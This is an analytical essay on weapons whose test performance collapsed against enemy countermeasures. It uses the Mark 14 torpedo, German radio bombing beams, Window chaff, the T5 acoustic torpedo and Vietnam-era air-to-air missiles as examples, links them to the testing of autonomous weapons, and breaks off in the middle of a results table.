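# Weapons that tested well but failed against an enemy's countermeasures, and what they predict for autonomous weapons

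## What a weapon's test score measures and how an enemy changes it

Many weapons that did well in trials, or in their first weeks of war, lost most of their effectiveness once an opponent acted against them. In Ukraine, the hit rate of the American Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, fell from 55% of shells fired in January 2023 to 6% in August, according to Kyiv Post, which cautioned that data for the later months were incomplete. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without further action by a person. How much this history predicts about their performance against an opponent who had no part in their tests depends first on what a test score counts.

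### A score made of stages

The standard score is the kill probability, which is the share of shots, or of engagements, that destroy the target. An engagement is one attempt against one target and may take several shots, so the two counts give different numbers for the same weapon. Writers sometimes mix the two. The Applied Physics Laboratory's *Surface-to-Air Guided Missile Systems* (1961), an American manual on the analysis of air-defence missiles, introduces kill probability as the chance that an engagement damages its target. Two chapters later it defines the term per missile, as the limit of the ratio of targets killed to missiles launched as the number of launches grows. The score also depends on what counts as a kill and when a launch begins. US damage categories of the time ranged from an aircraft that disintegrates at once to one that cannot land at its home base. A missile that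 sticks on its rail is a failure if counting starts when the operator presses the button, but is not counted at all if it starts when the missile leaves the launcher.

A shot must succeed at several stages to kill its target, and the score is the product of the success rates at each stage. *Statistical Methods of Reliability Determination* (U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command, 1969) gives a formula with five factors: pre-launch checks, launch, flight, interception and warhead. The rates are multiplied because each one counts only the missiles that got through the previous stage.

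Four stages are enough to show the logic. The crew must launch within the weapon's limits. An air-defence missile has a zone of effective fire: too high, and its fins have little air to steer with; too low, and the nearby ground interferes with homing and fuzing; too close, and the warhead has not yet armed. Next, the hardware must work. The sensor, which may be a radar, a heat seeker, a camera or a satellite receiver, must then hold the target until the weapon arrives. Finally the fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, must act at the right moment, and the warhead must do enough damage. So:

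kill probability per shot = launch within limits × working hardware × sensor holds target × fuze and warhead

The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Launch within limits | Working hardware | Sensor holds target | Fuze and warhead | Kill probability per shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range, no enemy action | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Enemy uses a decoy | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
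| Enemy uses a decoy and manoeuvres | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Poor hardware, no enemy action | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

The decoy and the poor hardware each lower the missile's success rate to 0.18. Someone who knows only that rate cannot tell whether to fix the hardware through better manufacturing or counter the decoy with a new sensor or new tactics.

Some published formulas contain this ambiguity. The "reliability" term in the Applied Physics Laboratory manual covers both missiles with broken parts and working missiles that enemy countermeasures have sent off course. An analyst can split the term into the chance that a missile works and the chance that a working missile gets close enough to its target, but this requires evidence about individual shots that crews in combat can rarely collect. The manual also leaves out electronic countermeasures because its author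 judged that an unclassified document could not treat them properly.

Firing more shots raises the success rate per engagement, but the gain shrinks if the shots tend to fail together. If two missiles each have a 0.55 chance of success, both fail about 20% of the time (0.45 × 0.45), so the engagement succeeds about 80% of the time. This calculation assumes that the shots succeed or fail independently. *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), the Union of Concerned Scientists' critique of American missile defence, states the same assumption before estimating how many warheads would get through. A decoy can make the assumption false. Two missiles at 0.18 each should together reach 0.33, but if whatever draws off one always draws off the other, the engagement stays at 0.18. Real interception records can look like this. According to *Iskander*, a study of a Russian ballistic missile by the British defence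 institute RUSI, Ukrainian defenders in 2025 often stopped either every missile in an attack or none.

A test score also applies only to the conditions of the test. If half of the invented missile's wartime shots meet the decoy, its kill probability per shot is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.18, or 0.37, and more testing without decoys would not produce that number. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, has reported the lethality of a guided rocket as a function of target type, target area, error in the target's location, and countermeasures. Results in that form let planners calculate a score for whatever mix of conditions they expect, although in war the enemy strongly influences that mix.

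### What an opponent can do

A countermeasure is any equipment or tactic an opponent uses to make a weapon miss, respond wrongly or go unused. Six kinds recur in the historical record.

- Jamming drowns a radio or radar signal in stronger noise. In New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* (2023), Ukrainian operators watch their drones lose the control signal and drop from the sky.
- Spoofing feeds a receiver a false signal that it accepts as true. A shell that works out its position from false satellite timing signals drifts off course, as Kyiv Post explained in its account of Excalibur.
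- A decoy is an object or signal that a sensor takes for the real target. An aircraft drops a burning flare, and a heat-seeking missile follows the flare. Chaff, a cloud of metallic strips, does the same to radar.
- Manoeuvre takes the target out of the weapon's path. American steam torpedoes of the Second World War left a trail of bubbles, and a ship whose lookouts saw it often had time to turn away, as Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, points out.
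- Hiding or switching off deprives the sensor of anything to hold. A radar crew under attack by a missile that homes on radar emissions can simply turn its transmitter off.
- Attacking the launcher stops the shots at their source. In July 1943 Japanese ships drove off the American submarine *Tinosa* while it was firing torpedo after torpedo at a crippled tanker.

Jamming, spoofing and decoys mostly lower the chance of success at the sensor stage, though they can also disturb a fuze. Manoeuvre can lower the chance of success at the launch stage as well, by keeping the target near the edge of the weapon's limits. Hiding from the weapon or attacking its launcher often has no effect on kill probability, which counts only shots fired. If enemy pilots spend a whole war flying below a missile's minimum altitude, the missile may keep its test score and destroy nothing. If crews learn to hold fire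 until conditions are good, the kill rate per shot will rise even though the weapon has become less useful.

The weapon's owner can respond with a counter-countermeasure, a change to the weapon or how it is used that restores its effect. Drone operators, for example, shift to another radio frequency. A satellite-guided bomb can carry a receiver that detects the direction of a jamming signal and ignores all signals from that side, while still using satellites elsewhere in the sky. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM*, on the American kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, notes that the enemy can then place several jammers in different directions. A test score therefore applies only to the equipment and tactics in use at the time.

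### When the enemy is not the cause

The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo failed badly in war for reasons that had little to do with the Japanese. Matthews cites at least 96 Mark 14s fired in 45 attacks during the defence of Luzon, in the Philippines, which sank three ships. That is about 3% of shots, or 7% of attacks if each ship was sunk in a separate attack. The torpedo had three faults. It ran roughly ten feet deeper than its setting. Its magnetic exploder, designed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, went off early or not at all. The firing pin of its ordinary contact exploder deformed on impact before it could detonate the charge. Each fault hid the others, so fixing one exposed the next. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the Navy officially admitted the depth error in August 1942, ordered the magnetic exploder disabled in June 1943, and fixed the contact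 exploder in September 1943.

Peacetime testing had not alerted the crews to any of these faults. Before production the Navy fired only two live shots with the magnetic exploder. One torpedo passed under a hulked submarine without exploding and the other sank it, as the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* recounts. By the binomial method in the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command manual, five successes in ten firings give 85% confidence that the true success rate is at least 0.30, while one success in two gives 49%. The depth error persisted through many more trials because the instrument that recorded depth and the mechanism that controlled it both sat where the water pressure differed from the pressure at the torpedo's true depth, so they made the same error. Testers at the Navy's torpedo station in Newport took their October 1941 results as a sign that the torpedoes ran deep,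 but according to the Naval Submarine League they did not tell the submarine commands at the time.

The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, blamed the crews. Firings with no enemy present showed that the torpedo was at fault. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood's men fired at moored fishing nets off Western Australia and found that the torpedoes ran 11 feet too deep on average. In August 1943 the Navy fired three at underwater cliffs in Hawaii, recovered the one that failed to explode, and took it apart.

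The same method works for other weapons. If a weapon still fails when its users repeat the shot without an opponent, the fault lies in the weapon or in how they handled it. If it succeeds, the opponent is the more likely cause of the original failure, although the strain of combat on the crew could also explain it. Few wartime failures can be checked this cleanly, and even the Mark 14's early misses must include some shots at ships that saw the wake and turned.

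### Three patterns over time

A weapon can fail immediately or lose its effect over time, and the timing affects what anyone could have predicted. Failure at first use means that a weapon falls far short of its test results when first used in combat against a given enemy. This happened with the Mark 14 and with American air-to-air missiles over Vietnam, where about one firing attempt in ten produced a kill. Decay means that a weapon works in its first fighting but loses effect as the enemy adapts. Excalibur guided munitions performed well when they arrived in Ukraine but became less effective as Russian forces adjusted their defences, according to confidential Ukrainian reports described in The Japan Times (2024). Lasting success means that a weapon keeps most of its effect after the enemy has had the time, the means and a reason to respond.

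When a weapon fails at first use, its trials left out something that already existed, such as the climate, the crews' training or the enemy's known tactics, and better trials might have included it. A later decline in effectiveness is harder to anticipate, because the enemy's countermeasure may not exist when the weapon enters service. Testers can have their own engineers invent countermeasures, but they cannot know whether these include the one the enemy will find. Lasting success is easy to misread, because the enemy may have lacked the money or time to develop a countermeasure, or may have collapsed first.

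A hit rate averaged over a whole war hides the difference between these patterns. A weapon that hits with 55% of its shots in the first half of a campaign and 5% in the second, over equal numbers of shots, has the same overall rate as one that hits with 30% throughout, so telling them apart requires dated records.

### Autonomous weapons and learned systems

The US Department of Defense calls a weapon system autonomous if, once someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This definition, from the department's 2023 directive as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The 2012 version said "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human". According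 to the Congressional Research Service, states have not agreed on an international definition, and the American categories depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is.

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data or simulated play instead of hand-written rules. A weapon that fires at anything matching a stored radar pattern can be autonomous without one. A drone can also use a learned system without being autonomous under the American definition, for example when its trained software only keeps the camera on a tank that a pilot has picked.

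Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. Software that learned to recognise tanks from summer photographs may do worse in snow. An adaptive opponent, one who studies a system and changes behaviour to exploit it, creates such a shift on purpose. Snowfall doesn't depend on the software's weaknesses, but a tank crew who discover that the software identifies tanks by their gun barrels will cover the barrel. A weapon's record in bad weather is therefore a weak guide to its record against an adaptive opponent.

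Autonomy changes which countermeasures matter. Jamming a pilot's radio link has no effect on a drone that needs no pilot, but a decoy that a pilot would have recognized may fool it. Official lists of the causes of failure do not always separate enemy action from faults in the weapon. The 2012 directive, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, listed malfunctions and software coding errors together with enemy cyber attacks.

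### Why famous failures are a biased sample

The best-known cases drew attention because something went wrong. Matthews wrote up the Mark 14 because he thought it "one of the saddest tales in all of Defense Acquisition". The older Mark 10 also ran too deep, by four feet. The Bureau of Ordnance told the fleet so in January 1942, crews could allow for the known error, and the problem drew little attention. Much of the detailed evidence comes from inquiries, and weapons that work reliably seldom prompt one.

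Secrecy and salesmanship bias the record in the opposite direction. Manufacturers and armed forces publicise good trial results, while performance against countermeasures tends to stay classified, as it did in the 1961 missile manual. These two biases may not cancel out. Famous failures can still show, step by step, how a particular countermeasure works, and that an enemy has used it effectively. Estimating how often weapons fail in this way would require data on every weapon of a given class, including those that nobody wrote up.

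## Wartime archives: radio beams, Window and torpedo decoys, 1940 to 1945

The Second World War left unusually good evidence on countermeasures, because historians can now read the papers of both sides. British files contain decrypted German signals, interrogations of captured airmen and dated reports from jamming units. German files record which aircraft flew and what their crews claimed. By comparing the two, historians can often work out when one side noticed the other's weapon, how much it understood, and how many weeks it took to respond.

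Measuring how much a response mattered is harder, because nobody flew the same raid both with and without jamming, and even simple counts disagree. For the bombing of Coventry on 14 November 1940, the official British despatch in The London Gazette (1948) gives nearly 500 German aircraft. *Thursday 14/Friday 15 November*, part of a study of the raid on the website Ghost Bombers, gives the RAF's estimate at the time as 330 and the German figure as 449.

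### Knickebein

Night bombers in 1940 were hard to shoot down, but their crews had great trouble finding anything smaller than a city. The Luftwaffe solved the problem by adapting a landing aid that airliners already used. A transmitter on the ground sent out two radio beams side by side, one carrying Morse dots and the other dashes, timed so that the dots filled the gaps between the dashes. A pilot heard dots on one side of the centre line, dashes on the other, and a steady note on the line itself. The Luftwaffe's version, Knickebein ("crooked leg"), used much larger aerials to produce a narrow beam that reached across England. A second beam, from another station, crossed it at the target. The crew followed the first beam until they heard the second, then released their bombs.

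ibiblio's *The Blitz*, a chapter of the RAF's official history, puts the system's accuracy at roughly a square mile, which was good enough for bombing a city but not a single factory. Crews needed no new equipment, because they could pick up the beams on the blind-landing set that every German bomber carried.

British engineers who examined one of these receivers from a crashed bomber noticed that it was far more sensitive than a landing aid needed to be. From this, prisoners' remarks and decrypted signals, R. V. Jones, a 28-year-old physicist in charge of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, concluded that the Germans could use radio beams to guide their bombers. An authority on radio waves objected that waves so short would not bend far enough around the earth to reach a bomber over England. Jones told Churchill, according to the American signals agency NSA, that if the RAF could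 find the beams it could jam them or lay false ones. Churchill ordered a search. On the night of 21 June 1940 an RAF aircraft flew into a beam less than half a mile wide that passed over Derby, home of the Rolls-Royce aero-engine works.

The first jammers were converted hospital diathermy sets, which use radio waves to heat tissue. They drowned the beam in noise. Engineers then built transmitters that sent out dots like the German ones. A pilot who had drifted into the dashes heard British dots filling the gaps, and took the steady note to mean that he was on course. The Post Office also misled German crews who took bearings from ordinary radio beacons, by picking up the beacons' signals and rebroadcasting them from England. One German wireless operator thought he had tuned in to Saint-Malo when he was listening to an English station, as a comrade recalled in *Disruption*, another part of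 the Ghost Bombers study. The Air Ministry had also built about seventy dummy airfields, which drew 36 attacks in June 1940 alone.

The official history says that the false British signal broadened the beam until it lost its accuracy, and that "bending" was the popular name for this. Popular accounts make the larger claim that the British "bent" the beams and led bombers to places of their choosing.

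The RAF had these measures ready when the mass night offensive began on 7 September, eleven weeks after the search flight. Their effect is uncertain. On 8 November Group Captain Addison, who commanded the RAF's jamming unit, No. 80 Wing, reported that German bombing had shown no marked accuracy and that prisoners often admitted to missing their targets. Successful jamming could explain this, but so could poor navigation. RAF crews, who had no beams to follow, were dropping most of their bombs miles from the target. London was also so large that an error of a few miles often did little to protect civilians. German bombers killed more than 13,000 civilians in September and October.

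### X-Gerät and the Coventry raid

X-Gerät worked on a higher frequency than Knickebein, which allowed a much narrower beam, about 100 yards wide at 200 miles. Three other beams crossed it shortly before the target. The first was the crew's signal to get ready. The second, called Oder, crossed 10 km before the bomb release point, and the third, called Elbe, crossed 5 km before it. A clock in the aircraft started at Oder, began to run backwards at Elbe, and released the bombs when it reached zero. Because Elbe was halfway between Oder and the release point, this method corrected for the aircraft's ground speed, whatever the wind.

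Only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, had X-Gerät. In one raid on Birmingham it put most of its bombs within 100 yards of the beam's centre line, which few bombers managed even in daylight. The unit's more important job was to drop incendiaries so that hundreds of ordinary bombers could aim at the fires. Addison warned in the same November report that X-Gerät would be "a stiffer problem" than Knickebein, and hoped to defeat it while only a few crews were using it.

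British jammers were already trying to do so, but they were sending the wrong note. Each beam carried its dots and dashes as an audible note, which British listeners had measured at 1,500 cycles per second when it was really 2,000. They thought the error didn't matter, since a man in a noisy bomber could hardly tell the two notes apart. But the crews of Kampfgruppe 100 used an instrument that turned the dots and dashes into the movement of a needle. Its filter let through only notes close to 2,000 cycles, so the British dots never reached the needle.

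The RAF could have found the filter before the Coventry raid. One of the unit's Heinkels came down on the Dorset coast on 6 November, eight days before the raid, but it sank while men were trying to recover it, and engineers had to work on waterlogged equipment. They found the filter and corrected the jammers only after the raid had burned the city.

The intelligence on the raid was good but incomplete. On 9 November a German headquarters sent Kampfgruppe 100 its instructions for an operation called "Moonlight Sonata", and codebreakers at Bletchley Park read them within two days. Another signal gave beam settings for three targets, which the Air Ministry plotted as Wolverhampton, Birmingham and Coventry. According to *Misdirection*, a captured pilot told a cellmate planted by British intelligence that a "colossal raid" on Coventry and Birmingham was coming. *Conclusions* quotes Jones as writing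 later that he never saw the report of that conversation, and adds that the codebreakers had nothing new to offer after the early hours of 12 November.

Much of what people know about the beams comes from Jones's memoir, *Most Secret War* (1978). The documents mostly support his account, though memoirs tend to flatter their authors. The *Introduction* to the Ghost Bombers study compares the memoir with the surviving decrypts and finds no significant contradiction. Jones remembered the "Moonlight Sonata" decrypt arriving on Sunday 10 November, but an Air Intelligence report written at the time dates it to the 11th.

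On the night of the Coventry raid, ten to thirteen aircraft of Kampfgruppe 100 lit the fires, and the rest of the force dropped about 500 tonnes of high explosive on and around them. The RAF flew 121 night-fighter sorties, which resulted in two brief combats and a claim of one damaged bomber, according to *Defence*. Correct jamming might not have saved the city, because the moon was full, the sky was clear, and a dozen experienced crews could probably have found it without beams.

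Five days later the corrected jammers disrupted a raid on Birmingham. The British also devised a false Elbe beam, laid 1 km after Oder instead of 5 km. The clock would then time 1 km, run back over another 1 km, and release the bombs 2 km after Oder, 8 km short of the proper point. The false beam was difficult to use because the Germans had learned from Knickebein to switch on their beams as late as possible. The RAF also bombed the transmitters. An October attack on invasion shipping at Cherbourg had accidentally put one station off the air for a month. After Coventry a few Whitley bombers attacked the stations on purpose and sometimes silenced one for a night.

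Six weeks after the correction, officials at Bletchley Park still doubted that the jamming worked. In a minute of 31 December, quoted in *Persistence*, one official asked whether the Luftwaffe could have bombed Coventry, Sheffield and the City of London with such concentration without the beams. The official proposed destroying the stations "even if the cost is heavy", apparently unaware that the RAF had been bombing them for weeks. At the time, the Luftwaffe was preparing more aircraft to use the beams. The archives date the correction to within a few days but do not show how much it reduced the accuracy of later raids.

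### Y-Gerät

The third system used a single beam. A ground station sent a signal to the bomber, a device on board sent it back, and the station worked out the distance from the delay. Controllers could then radio course corrections to the crew and tell them when to release the bombs.

Jones knew the system's code name, Wotan, from decrypts. An expert on German literature told him that Wotan was a one-eyed god, so Jones guessed that the system had one beam and would need some way of measuring distance. His guess was right, but only by luck, because he later found out that the Germans had called X-Gerät, which had several beams, "Wotan I". An anonymous German scientist had also sent the British embassy in Oslo a description of such a distance-measuring system in 1939.

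Y-Gerät measured a bomber's distance by the delay in its radio reply to a ground station. The Germans had chosen a frequency that the BBC's television transmitter at Alexandra Palace, unused since the start of the war, could also send on. The RAF used it to rebroadcast the bomber's reply, which falsified the delay and so the distance. They began at low power and raised it a little each night. German aircrews blamed the ground stations for bad signals, and the ground stations blamed loose wiring in the aircraft. According to one postwar account, only 18 of the 89 bombers sent out under Y-Gerät control in the first half of March 1941 received the order to release their bombs. When the Luftwaffe realised that the British had interfered from the start, its crews lost faith in all radio aids over Britain.

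The British jammed Knickebein before the Luftwaffe used it on a large scale. X-Gerät worked well for about three months before the British had a jammer with the right tone, and even then it is hard to prove that X-Gerät became less effective. Y-Gerät failed when it was first used. The Luftwaffe moved most of its bombers east in May 1941 for the invasion of the Soviet Union, so the record doesn't show whether a fourth system would have done better.

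### Window and the German night defences

By 1943 the RAF was the attacker, and the weapon under threat was the German night defence system, which depended on radar at every stage. Long-range sets gave warning of a raid. In each sector, one short-range Würzburg radar then tracked a bomber while another tracked a German fighter. A controller guided the fighter by radio until its crew could pick up the bomber on their own radar. Würzburg sets also aimed anti-aircraft guns.

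Window was the British code name for chaff. The length of the metal strips decides how well they work. A radio wave pushes the electrons in a strip back and forth along its length, and the current reflects at each end. If the strip is about half a wavelength long, each reflection arrives in step with the next push, so the current builds up and the strip sends out a strong echo. Averaged over every angle at which a falling strip might lie, the echo is as large as that of an object with this area:

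echo area of one strip ≈ 0.15 × wavelength²

The Würzburg worked at about 560 MHz, a wavelength of 0.54 metres, so the strip that reflected it best was about 27 cm long, with an echo area of about 0.04 square metres. A bundle of 2,000 strips came to about 86 square metres, enough to pass for a heavy bomber. The same strips worked against the fighters' radar, which used a wavelength of about 0.6 metres. The long-range sets used waves several times longer and were much less affected, so the Germans could still see a raid coming, but they could not pick out individual bombers to attack.

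The British knew these wavelengths because they had obtained the equipment. Paratroops took parts of a Würzburg from Bruneval, on the French coast, in February 1942, and a German crew defected to Scotland with a night fighter and its radar in May 1943.

Both sides had thought of Window, and both held it back. The British feared that the Luftwaffe would copy it and blind British radar, and the Germans gave up their own version for the same reason, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*. British tests had shown by early 1943 that it would work, according to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, but the government did not allow its use until July. Window would probably have saved some of the 872 aircraft that Bomber Command lost during those months in its campaign against the Ruhr. Secrecy hurt the Germans too, since they had done little to prepare their radar for a method they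 already understood.

The RAF first used Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. Each of the 791 bombers dropped a bundle of 2,000 strips every minute, according to TracesOfWar's *Now It Can Be Told*, a reprint of a magazine article from the period. Twelve bombers failed to return, compared with the 37 the RAF would have lost at the Ruhr campaign's loss rate.

| Raid or campaign | Bombers sent | Share that did not return |
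|---|---|---|
| Ruhr campaign, March to July 1943, before Window | 18,506 sorties | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24 July 1943 | 791 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 787 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 777 | 3.6% |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 740 | 4.1% |
| Berlin, 31 August | 622 | 7.6% |
| Berlin, 3 September | 320 | 6.3% |
| Nuremberg, 30 March 1944 | 795 | 11.9% |

These figures are losses per bomber sent, not kill probabilities. Window mainly reduced the number of engagements, and a German pilot who did find a bomber could shoot it down as easily as before.

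The Germans recovered by finding bombers without relying on the radars that Window had blinded. Three weeks before Hamburg they had tried out a tactic called Wild Boar, in which fighters gathered over the target and attacked any bombers they could see against the searchlights and fires. They used it widely after Hamburg. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, a chapter of the Canadian air force's official history, quotes the radar operator of a German night fighter over Berlin in August. He said that radar had nothing to do with his crew's success that night, and that they saw about twenty bombers in a short time. Other German aircraft lit up the bombers with white parachute flares dropped from above. Controllers also began broadcasting the position of the whole bomber stream so that fighters could fly into it and find targets on their own.

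New equipment followed more slowly. From late 1943 German night fighters received a radar called SN-2, which had a wavelength of more than three metres. Jamming it required strips about 1.7 metres long, and the 27 cm strips had almost no effect. The RAF did not learn the details until July 1944, when a German crew landed a fighter at an English airfield by mistake. The Germans also spread their other radars over many frequencies, so the British had to cut strips in many lengths. By the end of the war German search radars ranged from 34 to 240 MHz, according to gyges.dk's *Luftwaffe responses*.

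From the table, the Germans appear to have recovered within about five weeks, but the raids are not directly comparable. Bombers on their way to Berlin spent much longer over German territory than those going to Hamburg, which is near the coast. Storms brought down some of the aircraft lost on 2 August. After the old Stirling bombers suffered 16% losses on 31 August, the RAF sent only Lancasters and a few Mosquitoes three nights later, which must explain part of the fall in losses from 7.6% to 6.3%. According to RAF studies, sustained losses of 5% over three months would leave a bomber force unacceptably weak, and losses in the winter campaign against Berlin were 5.8%.

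Window kept working. Bombers that strayed outside the cloud of strips suffered most in the Berlin raids, which suggests that Window still protected those inside, and the RAF continued to drop it until the end of the war. By the autumn of 1944 British losses at night had fallen far below those of the previous winter, but by then the Germans had lost their radar stations in France and were short of fuel, so the archives cannot show how much of the fall was due to Window. The German strips that the British had feared came too late to matter much, since by 1944 the Luftwaffe had few bombers left to drop them.

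### The T5 torpedo and the noise-maker

In September 1943 German submarines began to use the T5 (*Zaunkönig*, or "wren"), a torpedo that steered towards noise. It ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two listening devices in its nose. Propellers hiss loudly as bubbles form and collapse around the blades, and the rudder turned the torpedo towards the side where the sound was louder. Its main targets were the convoy escorts, which had been sinking many submarines. It ran at 24 knots, so a faster ship could outrun it, and a very slow ship made too little noise to attract it.

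The first big test came between 19 and 23 September, when 21 submarines attacked two convoys, ONS 18 and ON 202, in the North Atlantic. The crews claimed to have sunk 12 escorts and 9 merchant ships, but they had sunk 3 escorts and 6 merchant ships and damaged a fourth escort beyond repair. The Germans lost three submarines.

Crews claimed to have sunk four times as many escorts as they had, partly because of the torpedo's design. It could home on the submarine that had fired it, so crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after a shot and could not watch the result. They counted explosions instead, and a torpedo that blew up in a ship's wake or at the end of its run sounded much like a hit. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, therefore had reason to think his new weapon a great success.

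The Allies responded in about two weeks, sooner than he could have expected. They had been using a homing torpedo since the spring, and intelligence had warned them that the Germans were working on one. The British countermeasure, called Foxer, was one or two mechanical noise-makers that a ship towed several hundred metres behind it. They were much louder than the propellers, so the torpedo turned towards them. They were also too small for it to hit, so it circled until it ran out of power. American escorts on the Atlantic route had a version by the end of September, and the Canadians built their own.

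Foxer's noise drowned out the ship's own sonar and revealed the ship to every submarine for miles. Towing the decoy also limited the ship's speed. An escort with its Foxer running was safer but less able to hunt submarines, so the T5 went on protecting submarines even when it hit nothing. Captains could instead slow down until their propellers were quiet, or make sharp turns on the way to a submarine, but both methods took time.

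One postwar tally lists about 640 T5s fired in action and 45 ships sunk, or 7% of shots. The total is rough, because many of the submarines that fired them were lost. It also doesn't show how well the T5 would have done without Foxer, because the torpedo was in use for only days before Foxer appeared. The Germans designed a successor, the T11, to ignore noise-makers, but the war ended before it was used in combat.

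The Allies took longer to counter radio-guided bombs. In August 1943 the Luftwaffe began to attack ships with the Hs 293, a small winged bomb with a rocket motor, and soon afterwards with the Fritz X, a heavy armour-piercing bomb. An operator in the launching aircraft watched a flare on the bomb's tail and steered it by radio with a joystick. On 9 September a Fritz X sank the Italian battleship *Roma*. The Allies fitted jammers to a few ships that autumn, but at first set them to the wrong frequencies, the same kind of error as in the X-Gerät case. An Hs 293 sank the British cruiser *Spartan* off Italy as late as January 1944. The Allies then learned from captured equipment which channels the bombs used, and by the Normandy landings in June dozens of ships carried suitable jammers. Allied fighters were also shooting down the launching aircraft, which had to fly slowly and steadily while the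 operator steered, so it is hard to divide the credit between jammers and fighters.

### Two weapons that lasted

Two Allied weapons remained effective until the end of the war, although they worked on principles that had failed for the Germans. Comparing each with its German counterpart gives some idea why.

Oboe was a bombing aid that, like Y-Gerät, measured distance by sending a signal to an aircraft and timing the reply. One station in England kept the aircraft on a curved path at a fixed distance that passed over the target. A second station measured how far along the path it had travelled and sent the release signal. The error was usually a few hundred yards. Each pair of stations could guide only one aircraft at a time, so fast, high-flying Mosquitoes carried Oboe and marked targets for the rest of the force. It also needed a clear line of sight, which limited it to targets about as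 far away as the Ruhr, so Bomber Command could not use it against Berlin.

The Germans noticed Oboe some months after its first use in December 1942 and began to jam it in the second half of 1943. By then the British were moving to a much shorter wavelength, which the German jammers could not reach. The British kept sending the old signals as well, so that the Germans would go on jamming them. Secrecy protected Oboe for its first few months. After that it lasted because the British had a replacement almost ready, and because few German fighters could catch the Mosquitos that carried it at 28,000 feet. The Luftwaffe had also moved from one beam system to the next, but the British had understood Y-Gerät before it entered service.

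Aircraft dropped the American Mark 24 torpedo beside submarines that had just dived. Like the T5, it homed on propeller noise. By the postwar American count, Allied aircraft used it in 204 attacks on submarines, sinking 37 and damaging 18. That is a sinking rate of 18%, about twice the rate for aircraft depth charges.

A submarine could have defeated the Mark 24 torpedo by outrunning it on the surface, since it made only 12 knots, or by running its motors very slowly while submerged, which would have given the torpedo little to hear. German commanders had no known reason to try either, because they do not seem to have learned that the weapon existed. The Allies called it a mine to hide what it was, and they ordered crews not to drop it where another submarine might see the attack or where it might run ashore. It was also easier to keep secret than the beams, which anyone with a suitable receiver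 could hear, or the T5, which left witnesses on other ships in the convoy. German commanders could learn little about the Mark 24 from their submarines, because crews it sank seldom got the chance to report anything and crews it missed had little to describe.

The Mark 24's record, unlike Oboe's, is therefore weak evidence of how a weapon performs against an informed enemy's countermeasures. Its 18% success rate was against crews who behaved as if the torpedo did not exist. Those conditions lasted two years, and we can only guess how quickly the rate would have fallen if the Germans had captured one. The German submarine service had its own acoustic torpedo from 1943 and knew exactly what such a weapon could detect.

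## An official inquiry: the Ault Report and air-to-air missiles over Vietnam

The archives of 1940 to 1945 seldom show how much of a weapon's failure the enemy caused. An official inquiry can come closer to establishing this, because its members can visit the factory, question the crews and compare combat results with shots fired at home. The US Navy opened such an inquiry into its air-to-air missiles in 1968. American fighters had been firing them at North Vietnamese aircraft for three years, with about one kill for every ten attempts, far fewer than the Navy and Air Force had expected from peacetime tests.

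### Two missiles and what they needed

The fighter's radar locks on to an aircraft and keeps a radio beam on it, and the Sparrow steers towards the reflection using a receiver in its nose. The missile therefore works at night and in cloud, from any direction, and at distances where the pilot cannot see the target. But the fighter must keep its beam on the target until the missile arrives, and if the radar breaks down or loses its lock, the missile has nothing to follow. According to Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), known as the Ault Report after the captain who directed it, a crew needed about 5.2 seconds to fire a Sparrow: 3.8 seconds for the radar to settle and pass its data to the missile, and 1.4 seconds after the pilot pulled the trigger. An aircraft in a 4 g turn at 350 knots changes its heading by about 60 degrees in that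 time.

The Sidewinder steers towards the heat of a jet engine and needs nothing from the fighter after launch, so the pilot can turn away at once. Ground crews could check its seeker by shining a flashlight at it and listening for its signal. The early AIM-9B had an uncooled sensor that picked up little except a hot tailpipe, so a pilot had to get behind his target and fairly close to it. Later versions cooled the sensor to detect fainter heat.

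### The test scores and the fighter without a gun

Angevine's *Adapting to Disruption* (2020), a study of how the two services responded to the air war over Vietnam, reports that the Sparrow had achieved kill rates of 80 to 90% in its developers' tests. Operational tests, which are supposed to resemble real use, predicted that 71% of Sparrows and 65% of Sidewinders would hit. Not every hit is a kill, so the predicted kill probability per shot would have been somewhat lower.

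Pentagon planners in the early 1960s expected aircraft to detect their opponents by radar and then exchange missiles at long range. Their main concern was a war with the Soviet Union, in which the targets would be large bombers. The F-4 Phantom, which became the main fighter of both the Air Force and the Navy, began as an interceptor to protect the fleet, and its designers gave it speed, range and a powerful radar but no gun. It could not turn as tightly as the Soviet-built MiG fighters, its crew could see little behind the aircraft, and its engines left a trail of smoke. Training followed the same reasoning. In a normal six-month training period, an Air Force fighter pilot flew more than 100 practice missions against ground targets and six against aircraft.

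The tests behind these choices had favored the missiles. Almost all the targets were drones flying straight at high altitude, and testers strengthened the drones' radar echo in many tests. Technicians stored and handled the missiles with care. When a shot failed, testers blamed bad maintenance or a badly run test and didn't count the failure against the design. Bad maintenance would be common in war, so the test scores left out many of the failures that crews would later meet.

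The figures from combat were much lower. Angevine takes the ones in the table mainly from histories by Marshall Michel and Steven Fino. The percentages are kill probabilities per shot, except in the last row, which counts attempted launches.

| Missile | Period | Fired | Kills | Share that killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, both services | 1965–68 | about 330 | about 27 | 8% |
| Sidewinder AIM-9B | 1965–68 | not given | not given | about 15% |
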